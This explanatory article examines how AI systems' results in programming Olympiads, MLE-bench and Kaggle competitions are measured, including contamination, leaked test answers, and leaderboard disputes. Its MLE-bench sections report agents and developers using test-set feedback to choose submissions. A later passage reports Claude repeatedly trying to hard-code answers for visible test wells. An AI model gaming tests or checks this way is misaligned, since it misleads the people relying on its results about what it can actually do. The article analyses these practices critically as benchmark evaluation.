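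GenCorrect reduces the number of submissions needed, but not the computing power. Ultra-CC scored 505 when it wrote 200 programs per problem and could submit them all, about the same as it did with 50 submissions chosen from up to 1,000 programs. Multiple attempts also explain how fairly small models can reach medal level. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports gold-medal performance on the 2025 IOI and ICPC problems for an earlier NVIDIA model, but when Ficek and colleagues gave that model one attempt per problem, it earned 37.2% of the IOI points, or about 223.

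The scores of 468 and 502 come from a rebuilt contest run on the researchers' own judging software. Ficek and colleagues used official test cases where they could get them and checked each problem with programs known to be right or wrong, so the tests are probably much better than randomly generated ones. They also removed the 2025 problems from their training data. But the models they started from, and the one that generated the worked solutions, all came out after the 2025 Olympiad, so they may already have been trained on its problems. A new Olympiad was the obvious way to test this.

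### The 2026 Olympiad, live but unsupervised

Ficek and colleagues ran Ultra-CC during the 2026 Olympiad in Tashkent, before the problems were public. It scored 535.4 out of 600. The best human contestant, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, and a gold medal required 361.12. People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) confirms Xu's top score.

The researchers say they had the same two five-hour sessions, ban on internet access, submission platform and limit of 50 submissions per problem as the contestants. They could submit once a minute. Since they used the contest's platform, the official tests presumably produced the score. But according to a footnote, the system was not an official contestant, the IOI did not supervise the run, and the result is an unofficial benchmark. Nobody independent checked that the team followed the time limits, internet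 ban and other rules.

For this run, the team had adjusted the system using the 2025 problems as practice. It retrained Ultra-CC on solutions from another model, GLM-5.2, and compressed it so that it ran 3.7 times as fast. Compression reduced its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8% of the points, which the team accepted in order to get many more attempts. In the last round the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem instead of 200, allowing up to 1,800 per problem in total. The model also wrote test generators, and the system ran all the programs on 100 generated inputs and used the results to choose the last ten submissions. The run used as many as 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 processors at once.

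The researchers therefore describe the result as a comparison under equal time and submission limits, but not equal resources. To their knowledge, no AI system had previously outscored the top human on an IOI problem set.

After the contest, they ran the standard version of GenCorrect on the same problems five times, and it averaged 521.72, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8. Every run beat the gold threshold by more than 130 points, so there is little doubt about gold-level performance. The lead over Xu is less secure, because at least one rerun fell below Xu's 498.27 and the live lead of 37 points is smaller than the 51-point spread between the best and worst reruns. The system would probably beat the top human score again on these problems, but not every time. The live score was only about 14 points above the rerun average, too little to show that the late adjustments helped.

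The 2026 scores give no sign that earlier exposure to the problems inflated the 2025 result. Ultra-CC scored 64 points above the gold threshold on the 2025 problems, and the standard reruns averaged 161 points above it on the 2026 problems. This comparison is only a rough check, because the two contests differed in difficulty.

### Who ran the test and who scored it

All these results came with comparisons to medals or human ranks, but the organisers' role varied a great deal.

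| Result | How the system took part | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 IOI | live, in an online AI track | programs submitted through an API |
| OpenAI, 2025 ICPC | live, alongside the human contest, under ICPC oversight | official ICPC judge |
| Google, 2025 ICPC | live and remote, under the organisers' guidance | ICPC confirmed the accepted programs |
| Ultra-CC, 2026 IOI | live, run by its developers without supervision | contest's submission platform |
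| Ultra-CC, 2025 IOI | rebuilt contest | developers' own software |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, Codeforces | one problem, five days after the round | testers' own computer |

No AI developer appears to have published a result as an official participant in the 2026 IOI or ICPC finals. The nearest example is from mathematics, where another Nemotron system took part officially in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), the official graders gave its proofs 30 out of 42 points, one above the gold threshold.

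During the contest, the system's own AI verifier had estimated about 32 points, and a separate panel of AI models came to roughly the same total. Both had given too much credit for Problems 3 and 6, where the official graders awarded one point each. The panel didn't expose the verifier's error because it made the same one, and the two-point difference was larger than the system's margin for gold.

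## MLE-bench: Kaggle competitions rebuilt for offline testing

A machine-learning competition is harder to rebuild than a programming contest. Anyone can write more test cases for a sorting program, but new ones for a skin cancer competition would require more photographs and diagnoses. MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in October 2024, therefore usually tests agents on part of the public training data and compares their scores with the scores people achieved on the original test.

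By March 2026, MLE-bench's main leaderboard had 28 entries, and the best medal rate had risen from 16.9% to 64.4%. The startup Disarray had reported 77.8%, but the maintainers moved that result to a separate table because the agent had received feedback from the test set.

### Choosing and splitting the competitions

Chan and colleagues started with 5,673 finished Kaggle competitions. They dropped the ones that Kaggle users had set up, then reviewed the remaining 586 and kept 75, looking for clear descriptions, scoring rules they could run themselves, and tasks that still require the skills of a working machine-learning engineer. The 75 range from spotting cactuses in aerial photographs to reading ink on ancient scrolls.

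The researchers also graded the competitions' difficulty by how long an experienced engineer would need to write a sensible solution, not counting the time to train a model. Twenty-two would take under two hours, 38 would take two to ten hours, and 15 would take longer. Many teams test only on the 22 easiest, known as MLE-bench Lite, because one run of the full benchmark takes 1,800 hours on a graphics processor (GPU).

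In a few competitions, Kaggle or the organisers had published the test answers, so MLE-bench uses the original test. In most of the others, it sets aside a tenth of the training data as a new test, so agents have slightly less to learn from than the human entrants had. Sometimes they have much less. In a competition on detecting whale calls, human entrants could train on four days of recordings, while agents train on two of those days and are tested on the other two.

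Rebuilding a competition for offline testing works only if the training and test data came from the same source, and Chan and colleagues chose competitions that met this condition. Some real competitions test entrants on data from a new place or a later period, which is often the hardest part. MLE-bench provides little evidence of how agents would do in those competitions.

### How a score becomes a medal

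Kaggle awards medals by rank, and the cut-offs depend on the number of teams. MLE-bench applies the same rules to all 75 competitions, including some in which Kaggle awarded no medals.

| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 |
| 250 to 999 | top 100 | top 50 | top 10, plus 0.2% of teams |
| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10, plus 0.2% of teams |

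In a competition with 2,000 teams, the top 14 get gold and the top 200 get at least bronze. In one with 200 teams, the top 80 get a medal, so an entrant only has to be somewhat better than average. The medal rate counts a medal in either competition as a success, so it is much weaker evidence of skill than beating the best humans.

MLE-bench awards an agent a medal if its score reaches that medal's cut-off on the competition's private leaderboard, which Kaggle used for its final ranking. In AI4Code, for example, entrants receive computer notebooks that mix code with explanatory text. The text passages are out of order, and entrants have to put them back among the pieces of code. The score is 1 minus twice the share of pairs that end up in the wrong order, so a perfect answer scores 1.

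BenMyoung's *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results* is a request to add the company Dalpha's Cobra Agent to the leaderboard. In the discussion under it, the user pjwb-hue gives the bronze threshold for AI4Code as 0.853, which corresponds to about 7.4% of pairs in the wrong order. Cobra Agent's three runs scored between 0.855 and 0.861, so each earned at least bronze. The best of the other agents scored 0.836, with 8.2% of pairs in the wrong order, and earned no medal.

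A full result normally covers three runs of 75 competitions, or 225 attempts, and each medal adds 0.44 percentage points to the medal rate. Cobra Agent's three AI4Code medals are therefore worth 1.3 points, while the runner-up's nearly equal score is worth zero. Hambardzumyan and colleagues prefer an agent's average position on the leaderboard for this reason. For rank R among N entries, they calculate

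P = 100 · (N − R)/(N − 1).

With 1,000 entries, the 100th has a P of 90.1 and the 101st a P of 90.0, although only the 100th gets a medal.

Chan and colleagues' best agent in 2024, which used OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged seven gold medals per run, while people need only five to qualify as a Kaggle Grandmaster. They caution that the data was modified and that the agents had newer technology, and in conference slides they describe the comparisons with humans as "not apples-to-apples". The distribution of medals suggests that the technology matters. The agent won gold in 9.4% of attempts but bronze in only 3.4%, although gold is much harder to get. An agent about as good as a typical bronze medallist should win bronze more often than gold. The agent probably won more golds because current standard methods far outperform all the original entries in some of the older competitions.

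### What the comparability check missed

The medal thresholds come from the old tests, so they are meaningful only if the new tests are about as hard. Chan and colleagues compared example submissions, and they also say that gold-medal submissions gave results consistent with the human leaderboard. The second check is more useful because it covers the range that matters for medals.

An example submission usually contains placeholder predictions made without training. Its score can therefore show that the answers in the two tests are similarly distributed, but that score would be the same even if the training data gave away the test answers. Several errors of this kind got through, and the maintainers now list known problems in 11 of the 75 competitions.

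In four of the competitions, files available to the agent reveal answers. One involves predicting which requests for a free pizza on an internet forum succeeded, and the data includes a field for the name of the person who gave the pizza. The maintainers say that competition should be dropped. Another involves locating smartphones precisely, and leaked log files make a perfect score trivial. The other two involve recognising gestures and finding structures in images of kidney tissue.

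The maintainers also list a speech-recognition competition with a wrongly built test set. The test should contain only speakers who are absent from the training data, but the data-preparation script doesn't separate them properly, so a model can benefit from training on voices that also appear in the test. The script also includes far too many kinds of label in the test, which probably makes the task harder, so the net effect on scores is unclear.

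If an agent exploited all four leaks and would otherwise have won no medals in those competitions, its medal rate would rise by 5.3 percentage points. That is far too little to explain the increase in medal rates since 2024, but it is more than the 3.1-point gap between first and fourth place on the main leaderboard in March 2026.

Three more competitions, all in the Lite set, have crowded leaderboards, where the top score is barely better than the median. One has four million training examples, so holding out a tenth gives a test set of about 400,000. Even at that size, an accuracy of around 95% has a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points. If hundreds of teams' scores are closer together than that, the choice of test examples can decide whether an agent gets gold or no medal.

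Other competitions have tiny test sets. The new test set for leaf classification has 99 examples, and the one for kidney tissue has three images. These images are large and contain many structures to find, but structures from the same kidney resemble one another.

The maintainers have postponed the fixes until a second version, because changing the tests would invalidate results already on the leaderboard. Until then, they ask teams to keep the faulty competitions in their overall scores. This keeps the agents roughly comparable with each other, but the comparison with people remains wrong on the competitions known to be faulty.

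### From 16.9% to 64.4%

The table shows some of the best results over time, leaving out those in the separate table.

| Date | Agent | Main model | Hours per competition | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 24 | 16.9% |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 24 | 31.6% |
| October 2025 | Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 43.6% |
| December 2025 | Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 59.6% |
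| February 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 61.3% |
| February 2026 | Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 64.4% |

The biggest gain was on competitions of medium difficulty, where the medal rate rose from about 8% for AIDE to 64% for the latest Famou-Agent. It rose from 36% to 80% on the easiest and from 12% to 42% on the hardest.

Better models account for only part of this. In the 2024 experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a medal rate of 0.8%, 4.4% or 8.7%, depending on which of three programs ran it. AIDE, the best of the three, was designed for Kaggle and kept prompting the model for improvements until time ran out. The other two often stopped early, sometimes within minutes.

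Small differences near the top of the main leaderboard mean little. First and fourth place are seven medals apart out of 225 attempts, which is less than two standard errors. Those standard errors cover only the variation between runs on the same 75 competitions. The choice of competitions could add an error of up to about 5.5 points when predicting how an agent would do on other Kaggle competitions.

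The maintainers stopped accepting new results in April 2026, so 64.4% doesn't reflect the models released since then.

### Medals lost in choosing the final answer

An agent may write dozens of programs for a competition, but only one counts, and the agent has to choose it without seeing test scores. In the AIRA-dojo study, Toledo and colleagues had agents choose by five-fold cross-validation. Each program divides its training data into five parts, trains on four and predicts the fifth, then repeats this until it has predicted each part once. The agent submits the program with the best average score.

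On the researchers' 22 Lite competitions, choosing submissions by test score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, or two or three medals per run. Their best agent won medals in 47.7% of competitions, or 10 or 11 per run. For every four or five medals it won, it had probably written a medal-winning program for one more competition but submitted a different one.

Chan and colleagues gave a GPT-4o agent 100 hours per competition and, every hour, graded the program it currently considered best. The number of medals occasionally fell because the agent had replaced a good program with one that only looked better in its own tests.

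AIRA2, the agent from Hambardzumyan and colleagues, sets aside a fifth of the training data to make its scoring more reliable, so it learns from less data than other agents do. Its best version still reached an average P of 81.5 after 24 hours on a 30-competition subset, compared with 72.7 for the strongest other agent. Better validation may have recovered some of the missing medals, but AIRA2 also had eight GPUs and a better way of fixing bugs.

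### Agents that saw test scores

A much easier way to win the missing medals is to let the agent see how its programs score on the test set. Developers can do this because they run MLE-bench on their own machines, where they need the test answers to grade the final result.

In *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*, hundredwz (2026) submitted a medal rate of 62.66% for LoongFlow, whose code the team had published. Another user, AtrixTang, read the code and objected that LoongFlow graded every new program against the real test answers and used the score to guide its search. AtrixTang called this equivalent to training on the test set and asked for a separate leaderboard. According to AtrixTang, LoongFlow's developers had already acknowledged the practice elsewhere, and they did not dispute it in this discussion.

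A third user, JunnHuo, pointed out that nobody could check for the same practice in submissions without public code. The maintainer joe-needham replied that submissions did not have to include source code or full details of the method, though the leaderboard showed whether code was available. He added LoongFlow's result on 20 February 2026.

Disarray used four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and reported its 77.78% in the same month. The company said it had used test-set feedback, but it published no code, so outsiders can't tell exactly how. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Team Reclaimed the Top Spot*, an article that favours the Chinese company Baidu, reports that the agent received yes-or-no feedback from the test set and used outside data. It also reports that Disarray had an error of exactly zero on a GPS task. If this was the smartphone competition, the leaked log files could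 explain the perfect score without any feedback.

The maintainers eventually moved Disarray and LoongFlow to a table of additional submissions, on 23 March according to Machine Heart. Disarray beat the best result on the main leaderboard by 13.3 points. Toledo and colleagues found that an agent could gain at most about that much by using test scores to choose its final program. But they tested a different agent on easier competitions, so their finding doesn't show that feedback explains Disarray's whole lead. LoongFlow used test scores throughout its search and still did no better than several agents that reported no such feedback, though most of those agents used larger models.

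### Accusations against entries on the main leaderboard

Later in March, a critic on the benchmark's GitHub page accused the maintainers of applying the new rule unevenly. The critic, who stated no affiliation, had gone through the public code and papers for every submission and named two other agents that allegedly used test scores.

The more serious accusation concerned Baidu's Famou-Agent, which held first place with 64.44%. The critic said that code in its public repository graded each program on the test data and ranked it by

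1/(1 + e^(−s)) + m,

where s is the test score, with its sign reversed if lower scores are better. The bonus m is 1 for bronze, 2 for silver, 3 for gold and 0 for no medal. Because the first term is always below 1, any program with a medal would rank above every program without one. A search that used this formula would be optimising directly for medals.

The Famou-Agent team said its feedback came only from a separate validation set, and Machine Heart also reports that the 64.44% score involved no private feedback. The critic replied that the repository contained no code for scoring on a validation set, and that the team had emptied the repository on 15 March, after users raised concerns about test-set feedback.

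This accusation is specific but unconfirmed. The code came from an example for one competition, on detecting insults, and may not be what the team ran for the benchmark. In the discussion of Dalpha's entry, BenMyoung also noted that Famou-Agent's link led to version 1 of the agent, not the version behind the top score. The maintainers left all three Famou-Agent results on the main leaderboard.

The second agent, KAPSO, from the company Leeroo, had a medal rate of 50.67%. According to the critic, KAPSO graded every valid submission on the test set and stopped as soon as one won a medal. The critic said KAPSO's paper disclosed this, so the dispute is mainly about how much it matters.

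MLE-bench counts medals, so a yes-or-no signal of whether a program has won one identifies exactly the programs that count. The critic considered such a signal much milder than a full test score, which is true for most purposes but not for this benchmark. Suppose each program has an independent 5% chance of a medal. An agent that submits one program succeeds 5% of the time, while an agent that can try up to 20 and stop at the first medal succeeds 64% of the time. Real programs from the same search resemble each other, so the gain would be smaller. But Chan and colleagues found that o1-preview's medal rate doubled from 16.9% to 34.1% when they counted a competition as a success if any of eight separate runs won a medal.

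By the critic's count, only 15 of the 28 entries on the main leaderboard had published a complete implementation, eight had published part of their material, and five had published neither code nor a technical report. The maintainers had separated two teams that disclosed test-set feedback but had treated entries that nobody could check as compliant. The critic argued that this rewarded secrecy and proposed a single leaderboard with columns for hardware, outside knowledge and test-set feedback.

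The complaint about incentives is a good one, but a single leaderboard would have put Disarray back in first place, with only a note in another column warning that its score meant something different. AtrixTang had answered a similar proposal in February by saying that disclosing the use of test scores doesn't make it a valid method. Separating known cases makes sense, as long as readers don't assume the maintainers have checked everything left on the main leaderboard.

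### Unequal hardware, time and outside knowledge

The critic also argued that the main leaderboard was never a fair comparison, because the agents had very different resources. MLE-bench recommends running agents for 24 hours on one A10, a fairly modest GPU, but only asks teams to report when they use something else. Entries ran for 12 to 36 hours, on hardware ranging from one older V100 to two H100s. The critic estimated that the best-equipped entry's GPUs were up to seven times as fast as the weakest entry's.

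In 2024, the number of GPUs would hardly have mattered. Chan and colleagues tested a GPT-4o agent with no GPU, one GPU and two GPUs, and its medal rates were 9.1%, 8.7% and 10.2% respectively, which are statistically indistinguishable. In the logs they read, the agent never tried to use the second GPU.

Newer agents make better use of their computing time. PiEvolve, from the company Fractal, had a medal rate of 52.0% with 12 hours per competition and 61.3% with 24, using the same models. AIRA2 runs experiments on eight GPUs at once, so 24 hours gives it 192 GPU-hours. But Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that it beats the strongest other agents with only 24 GPU-hours, or three hours of running time, which is a fairer comparison.

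The rest of the set-up also affects scores. When Toledo and colleagues ran AIDE in their own environment, its medal rate was more than 10 points above the published result. They used a much faster GPU, but their software also differed, so the gain isn't due to hardware alone. Improving the agent itself raised the best rate on the Lite set by about 8 points, from 39.6% to 47.7%. A team that compares its new agent with an old published score could easily credit the agent with a gain that came from the environment.

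According to the critic, some agents also searched the web for winning solutions or came with a collection of models recommended for the benchmark's tasks. Chan and colleagues had forbidden agents to view other people's solutions. *MARS* (2026), which introduced one of the leading agents, notes that it is hard to tell which change improved an experiment's result. The leaderboard has the same problem, because teams change the model, software, hardware and available knowledge all at once.

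### An old winning method in a new entry

Even without web access, an agent may draw on past solutions that were in its model's training data. In 2024, Chan and colleagues found no relationship between how familiar GPT-4o was with a competition's web pages and how well it did in that competition. Rewriting all 75 descriptions to make the competitions harder to recognise barely changed the medal rate, which was 8.4% compared with 8.5% for the originals. They warned that these results might not hold for later models.

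The dispute over Cobra Agent's AI4Code result shows how hard this is to judge in a particular case. After Dalpha published some of the agent's code, pjwb-hue compared it with the solution that won the Kaggle competition in 2022. The two shared six design choices, including how they represented a passage's position and arranged the text for the model. The second-placed human team used a very different method. Cobra Agent replaced the winner's language model with a newer one.

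MLE-bench's plagiarism checker compares code and flags only close matches, so a program that uses the same method in newly written code would probably pass. pjwb-hue did not accuse Dalpha of wrongdoing and thought the model could have learned the method from public Kaggle material. The medal is still evidence that Cobra Agent can build a working solution, but weak evidence that the agent would have found the method in 2022.

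Another user, snl3576, asked about the tool Cobra Agent used to check whether its submissions were valid. MLE-bench's own checker gives no score, but Dalpha's tool ran the full grading program, which also calculates the score and any medals. BenMyoung replied that the tool discarded those results and returned only the file's validity to the agent. The published part of the code is consistent with that answer, but Dalpha kept the rest private, so outsiders can't confirm it.

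Cobra Agent would have taken first place on the main leaderboard, but the maintainers paused all submissions on 24 April 2026 while they worked on new criteria. Dalpha said it would update its entry once those appeared. The pause was still in force on 14 May, when warlockee (2026) submitted another agent in *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*. That submission, still open in June, included a disclosure statement that the agent had received no signals from the test set.

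Orze won medals in 20 of 22 competitions in a single run. But its list left out the official Lite competition on New York taxi fares because of what warlockee described as a grading error. The list instead included Spaceship Titanic, which is not in the Lite set, and Orze won gold in it. On the official list, with the taxi competition counted as a failure, Orze would have 19 medals, a rate of 86.4%.

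## AI agents scored by Kaggle itself

Kaggle accepts late submissions to many finished competitions and scores them on the original secret test data. Developers can therefore compare an agent with the human entrants without the custom test sets that MLE-bench relies on. But those entrants competed years ago, and Kaggle gives no medals for late submissions.

### Agent K and the Grandmaster claim

In November 2024, researchers at Huawei and University College London presented an agent called Agent K in *Large Language Models Orchestrating Structured Reasoning Achieve Kaggle Grandmaster Level*. In the abstract, they credited it with six gold, three silver and seven bronze medals and called this equivalent to Grandmaster, Kaggle's highest title, for which people need five golds. They also placed it in the top 38% of 5,856 human competitors and compared its overall skill to an Expert's, two levels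 below Grandmaster. Both descriptions can be accurate, because bad results lower an agent's average skill level but not its medal count.

A later revision of the paper, *Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance* (Grosnit, Maraval and colleagues, 2024), dropped "Grandmaster" from the title and explained the medals more carefully. The researchers had Agent K submit predictions for 81 competitions through Kaggle's programming interface. They then looked up its rank on each private leaderboard and applied Kaggle's medal rules, even to competitions where Kaggle had awarded no medals.

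| | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitions that awarded medals | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Other competitions | 5 | 4 | 12 |

Kaggle awards medals in its Featured and Research competitions, which often have prize money and attract the strongest entrants. The other competitions in the study were mostly for practice or run by community members. One had only 13 teams, so fifth place would have counted as bronze. Agent K achieved four golds in medal-awarding competitions, one short of the Grandmaster requirement, but only after those competitions had closed.

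The age of the competitions also helped the agent. Three of the four golds came from Galaxy Zoo, Give Me Some Credit and StumbleUpon, all more than ten years old. When Grosnit and colleagues excluded submissions that used models released after a competition's deadline, 19 of the 29 medals remained. Excluding them removes only part of the advantage, because the language model that wrote the code had learned from years of later experience with such problems.

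In the revised paper, Agent K's rating is slightly above the median for Kaggle Masters, the level below Grandmaster. This puts it in the top 18% of the 7,311 people who had entered at least three of the same competitions. The rating may still overstate the agent's ability, because strong competitors have less reason to try hard in practice competitions.

Agent K also beat more than 88% of the participants in each of two practice competitions that ended in May 2024 and June 2025, after its newest language model's training data had been collected. Its good results therefore can't all come from remembered solutions. In competitions of that size, though, bronze usually requires a place in the top 10%.

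### The same agents on custom and official tests

Grosnit and colleagues contrast their official rankings with earlier work that used offline data, but they don't measure how much the choice of test matters. *KompeteAI* (Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of test directly. It uses 15 competitions from the easy part of MLE-bench, all of which had small datasets and still accepted late submissions, and compares the medals that agents won on MLE-bench's tests with those they won on Kaggle's. The medal counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

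| Agent and model | MLE-bench test | Kaggle's test | Same competition on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, o1-preview | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| R&D-Agent, o1-preview | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| AIDE, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| R&D-Agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| ML-Master, DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| MLE-STAR, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 9 | 3 |

Every agent won fewer medals on Kaggle, and the total fell by half. Kulibaba and colleagues conclude that MLE-bench inflates medal rates.

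Six of the nine Kaggle medals came in competitions where the same agent had won nothing on MLE-bench (last column). That would rarely happen if the custom tests were simply easier, so much of the disagreement is probably chance. Each agent ran only once, and the two tests come with different data files, so an agent may have written quite different programs for them.

The agents won 15 medals only on MLE-bench and six only on Kaggle. If both tests were equally hard, a split at least this uneven would happen about 8% of the time. That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because all six agents attempted the same 15 competitions. MLE-bench's custom tests are probably somewhat too easy, but this experiment is too weak to justify halving the leaderboard's top score of 64.4%. The comparison also leaves out KompeteAI, the researchers' own agent, for which they report a 51.5% medal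 rate on MLE-bench's easy set.

The second experiment used 11 competitions from 2024 and 2025, so that human entrants and agents had access to nearly the same tools. No agent won a medal. KompeteAI did best, beating 14% of the human participants on average, compared with 47.6% in the 15 older competitions.

Newer technology probably explains some of that drop, but the recent competitions were also harder. Kulibaba and colleagues chose competitions with large prizes and many active entrants, who could collect outside data and work for months. The agents had six hours and mostly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small, fast model. Agent K's results in the two recent practice competitions also suggest that how strong the other entrants are matters at least as much as the competition's date.

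Official rankings can also show how much a language model adds to older kinds of automation. *AgentGA* (2026) compared several systems in 16 competitions, using Kaggle's official leaderboards. The agent AIDE beat 57.6% of human entrants on average. AutoGluon, conventional software that trains and combines a preset range of models without a language model, beat 57.9%. The new agent, AgentGA, beat 71.1% and ranked above AIDE in 14 of the 16 competitions and above AutoGluon in 11. Beating 71% of entrants is still well short of a medal in a large competition.

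### An autonomous agent in open competitions

CoMind is the best-documented case of an autonomous agent entering Kaggle competitions that were still open. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) entered it in eight. The agent used OpenAI's o4-mini and had at most 24 hours per competition on one graphics processor. It first collected the best public code and the most popular discussions from each competition's Kaggle pages. Several copies of the agent then wrote and tested new programs in parallel, and the researchers submitted the resulting predictions to Kaggle.

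The last column of the table shows which medal each rank would earn under the thresholds that MLE-bench uses.

| Competition | Live rank | Teams | Medal level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground S5E9 | 4 | 1,966 | gold |
| MABe Behavior | 3 | 51 | gold |
| Impostor Hunt | 26 | 1,037 | silver |
| RSNA Aneurysm | 35 | 788 | silver |
| China Real Estate | 43 | 437 | silver |
| Diamond Price | 8 | 67 | silver |
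| DIG4BIO Raman | 22 | 167 | silver |
| ARIEL 2025 | 90 | 827 | bronze |

All eight ranks are at medal level, although not all of these competitions award medals. On MLE-bench, CoMind's medal rate was 36%, so it looked much better on the official platform than on the rebuilt benchmark.

The main reason is probably timing. These are positions on the provisional leaderboards of unfinished competitions, whereas MLE-bench compares agents with people's final results. In a competition lasting months, many teams make their best submissions near the end and new teams keep joining, so third place among 51 teams is weak evidence of where an entry will finish.

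CoMind also built on public code written by other people. Its entry beat the best public code in five of the eight competitions. In the other three, submitting a copy of that code would have scored at least as well. Human entrants use public code too, so this is fair within the contest, but CoMind's rank partly reflects the quality of the code it started from.

In Impostor Hunt, where entrants had to spot the fake text in each pair, the agent's local evaluation was almost useless. The dataset was so small that CoMind checked its programs on only ten examples. Its local accuracy reached 100% within seven hours, after which the score couldn't show whether a change had helped. A program with 90% accuracy would get all ten examples right 35% of the time. In Kaggle's official scoring, CoMind placed 26th, behind the best public code.

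### How a rank can fall when a competition closes

A provisional Kaggle rank can also change without new submissions. The following invented example shows how an agent can lose its medal when Kaggle switches to the private test data.

Suppose a competition has 1,000 teams and scores accuracy on 2,000 public examples. An agent writes and submits 20 programs, each with a true accuracy of 90%. Each program's public score has a standard error of about 0.67 percentage points. If the programs' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the best of the 20 public scores will be about 0.4 points too high on average. The agent selects that program and ranks 60th.

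The private examples played no part in the choice, so the expected private score is 90%, and the agent loses its 0.4 points. If that part of the leaderboard has 25 teams for every tenth of a point, and their scores stay the same, the agent drops about 100 places, to 160th, and out of the medals, even though its program hasn't changed. In practice the drop would usually be smaller, because rivals who chose their programs the same way would lose points too.

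Agents can also lose places by choosing the wrong program to submit, as they did on MLE-bench. DrivenData's *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions* reports the same problem on another contest platform, in tests that included a contest on screening young children's literacy. DrivenData therefore lists each agent's final and best results separately, and only the final result is comparable to a contest rank.

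### People who compete through agents

The strongest documented results of 2026 come from people who let agents write the code but made many of the decisions themselves. In *I Stopped Coding for 11 Weeks — and Still Placed 3rd on Kaggle*, darragh describes finishing third of about 3,000 with a teammate, Raja Biswas, in a competition on translating 4,000-year-old Akkadian tablets into English. They used Anthropic's Claude Code.

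Over the eleven weeks, darragh sent about 10,600 messages and received about 267,000 from the agent, though these totals include some other projects. darragh decided which data to extract, which sources to trust, when to retrain the models and what to try next. When left alone, the agent often made choices that looked reasonable but were wrong. It once picked a text-matching library that was 100 times slower than the alternative. darragh kept adding rules to prevent such mistakes, and by the end the agent's instruction file was 681 lines long.

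Some of the decisive work depended on details of the task, such as how to mark gaps in the text where tablets were broken. Correctly using the markers the competition required raised the team's score by two points and moved it into the top 20 on the provisional leaderboard.

NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding* reports a first-place finish in a March 2026 practice competition to predict which customers would leave a telecoms company. Agents based on GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote over 600,000 lines of code and ran 850 experiments. The final entry combined 150 of the resulting models. A person guided the agents through a method that Kaggle Grandmasters had already worked out, so the agents mainly contributed speed. The win doesn't count towards the Grandmaster title because it came in a practice competition.

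Agents also wrote nearly all the code for the entry Lukyanenko describes in *How AI agents helped me win a Kaggle silver medal*. The team finished 93rd of more than 6,000 in a three-month competition on predicting the geology around oil and gas wells. Lukyanenko chose the direction of the work and had to catch serious errors. Kaggle showed entrants three test wells but replaced them with hidden ones when it scored a program. Claude repeatedly tried to hard-code the answers for the three visible wells, which could have produced an excellent local score but would have been useless on the hidden wells.

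These results don't show how the agents would have ranked alone, because in the first and third cases people corrected errors that would have hurt the entry. *AgentGA* cites an older result in which a person working with ChatGPT beat only 41% of entrants, so a human partner doesn't guarantee a high rank.

To earn the Grandmaster title as people do, an agent would have to win gold repeatedly in open, medal-awarding competitions without human guidance. Agent K's golds came too late, and CoMind's ranks were provisional. Both agents also used models that are now well out of date, so their results are a poor guide to what an autonomous agent could achieve today. To settle the question, researchers would need final ranks from a series of live competitions, chosen in advance and reported regardless of how the agent did.

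Each Kaggle competition has its own rules, which could limit such a test. At least one organiser, the university programme ML Marathon, welcomes agents in its Kaggle challenges, where its *Code of Conduct & Rules* calls them "allowed and expected", with conditions. The people behind the three 2026 entries also describe their use of agents openly, so Kaggle is evidently more permissive than AtCoder or Codeforces. But permission to use an agent as a coding assistant doesn't necessarily cover an account that an agent runs on its own.

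Kaggle may eventually hold separate contests for agents. In *Agent 時代の Kaggle 展望*, a talk on Kaggle's future in the age of agents, Ishihara (2026) quotes Kaggle's Meg Risdal as calling for "competitions, but for models and agents". Such contests would officially rank agents against each other, but comparing them with human experts would still require both to work on the same problem at the same time.

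## GPU code: when timing differs between machines and leaderboards

Contests for GPU code score a program by its running time, which depends not only on the code but also on the machine, its installed software and even its temperature. The same program can therefore get different scores, whereas a file of Kaggle predictions always gets the same one. Two official times are comparable only if they come from the same set-up.

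### Kernels, tolerances and average times

A GPU does thousands of calculations at once, so it is the standard hardware for running AI models. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers). Most researchers never write one, because the PyTorch library includes kernels for common operations. Specialists write faster ones for particular cases in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system for its GPUs, or in Triton, a language that hides some of the hardware's details.

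Much of this work consists of avoiding memory transfers. Suppose a program applies three simple operations in turn to a large table. Three separate kernels each read the table from memory and write it back, which makes six transfers. Combining the operations into one kernel, which programmers call fusion, reduces this to two transfers and can make the program up to three times as fast if memory is the bottleneck.

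A kernel has to give the right answer, but not the same digits as the original. Computers round numbers, so the order of the calculations can change the result. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 from left to right, because rounding removes the 1, while subtracting first gives 1. Judges therefore accept small differences from a reference answer, up to a limit called the correctness tolerance. A typical rule accepts an output y if

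|y − r| ≤ a + b · |r|,

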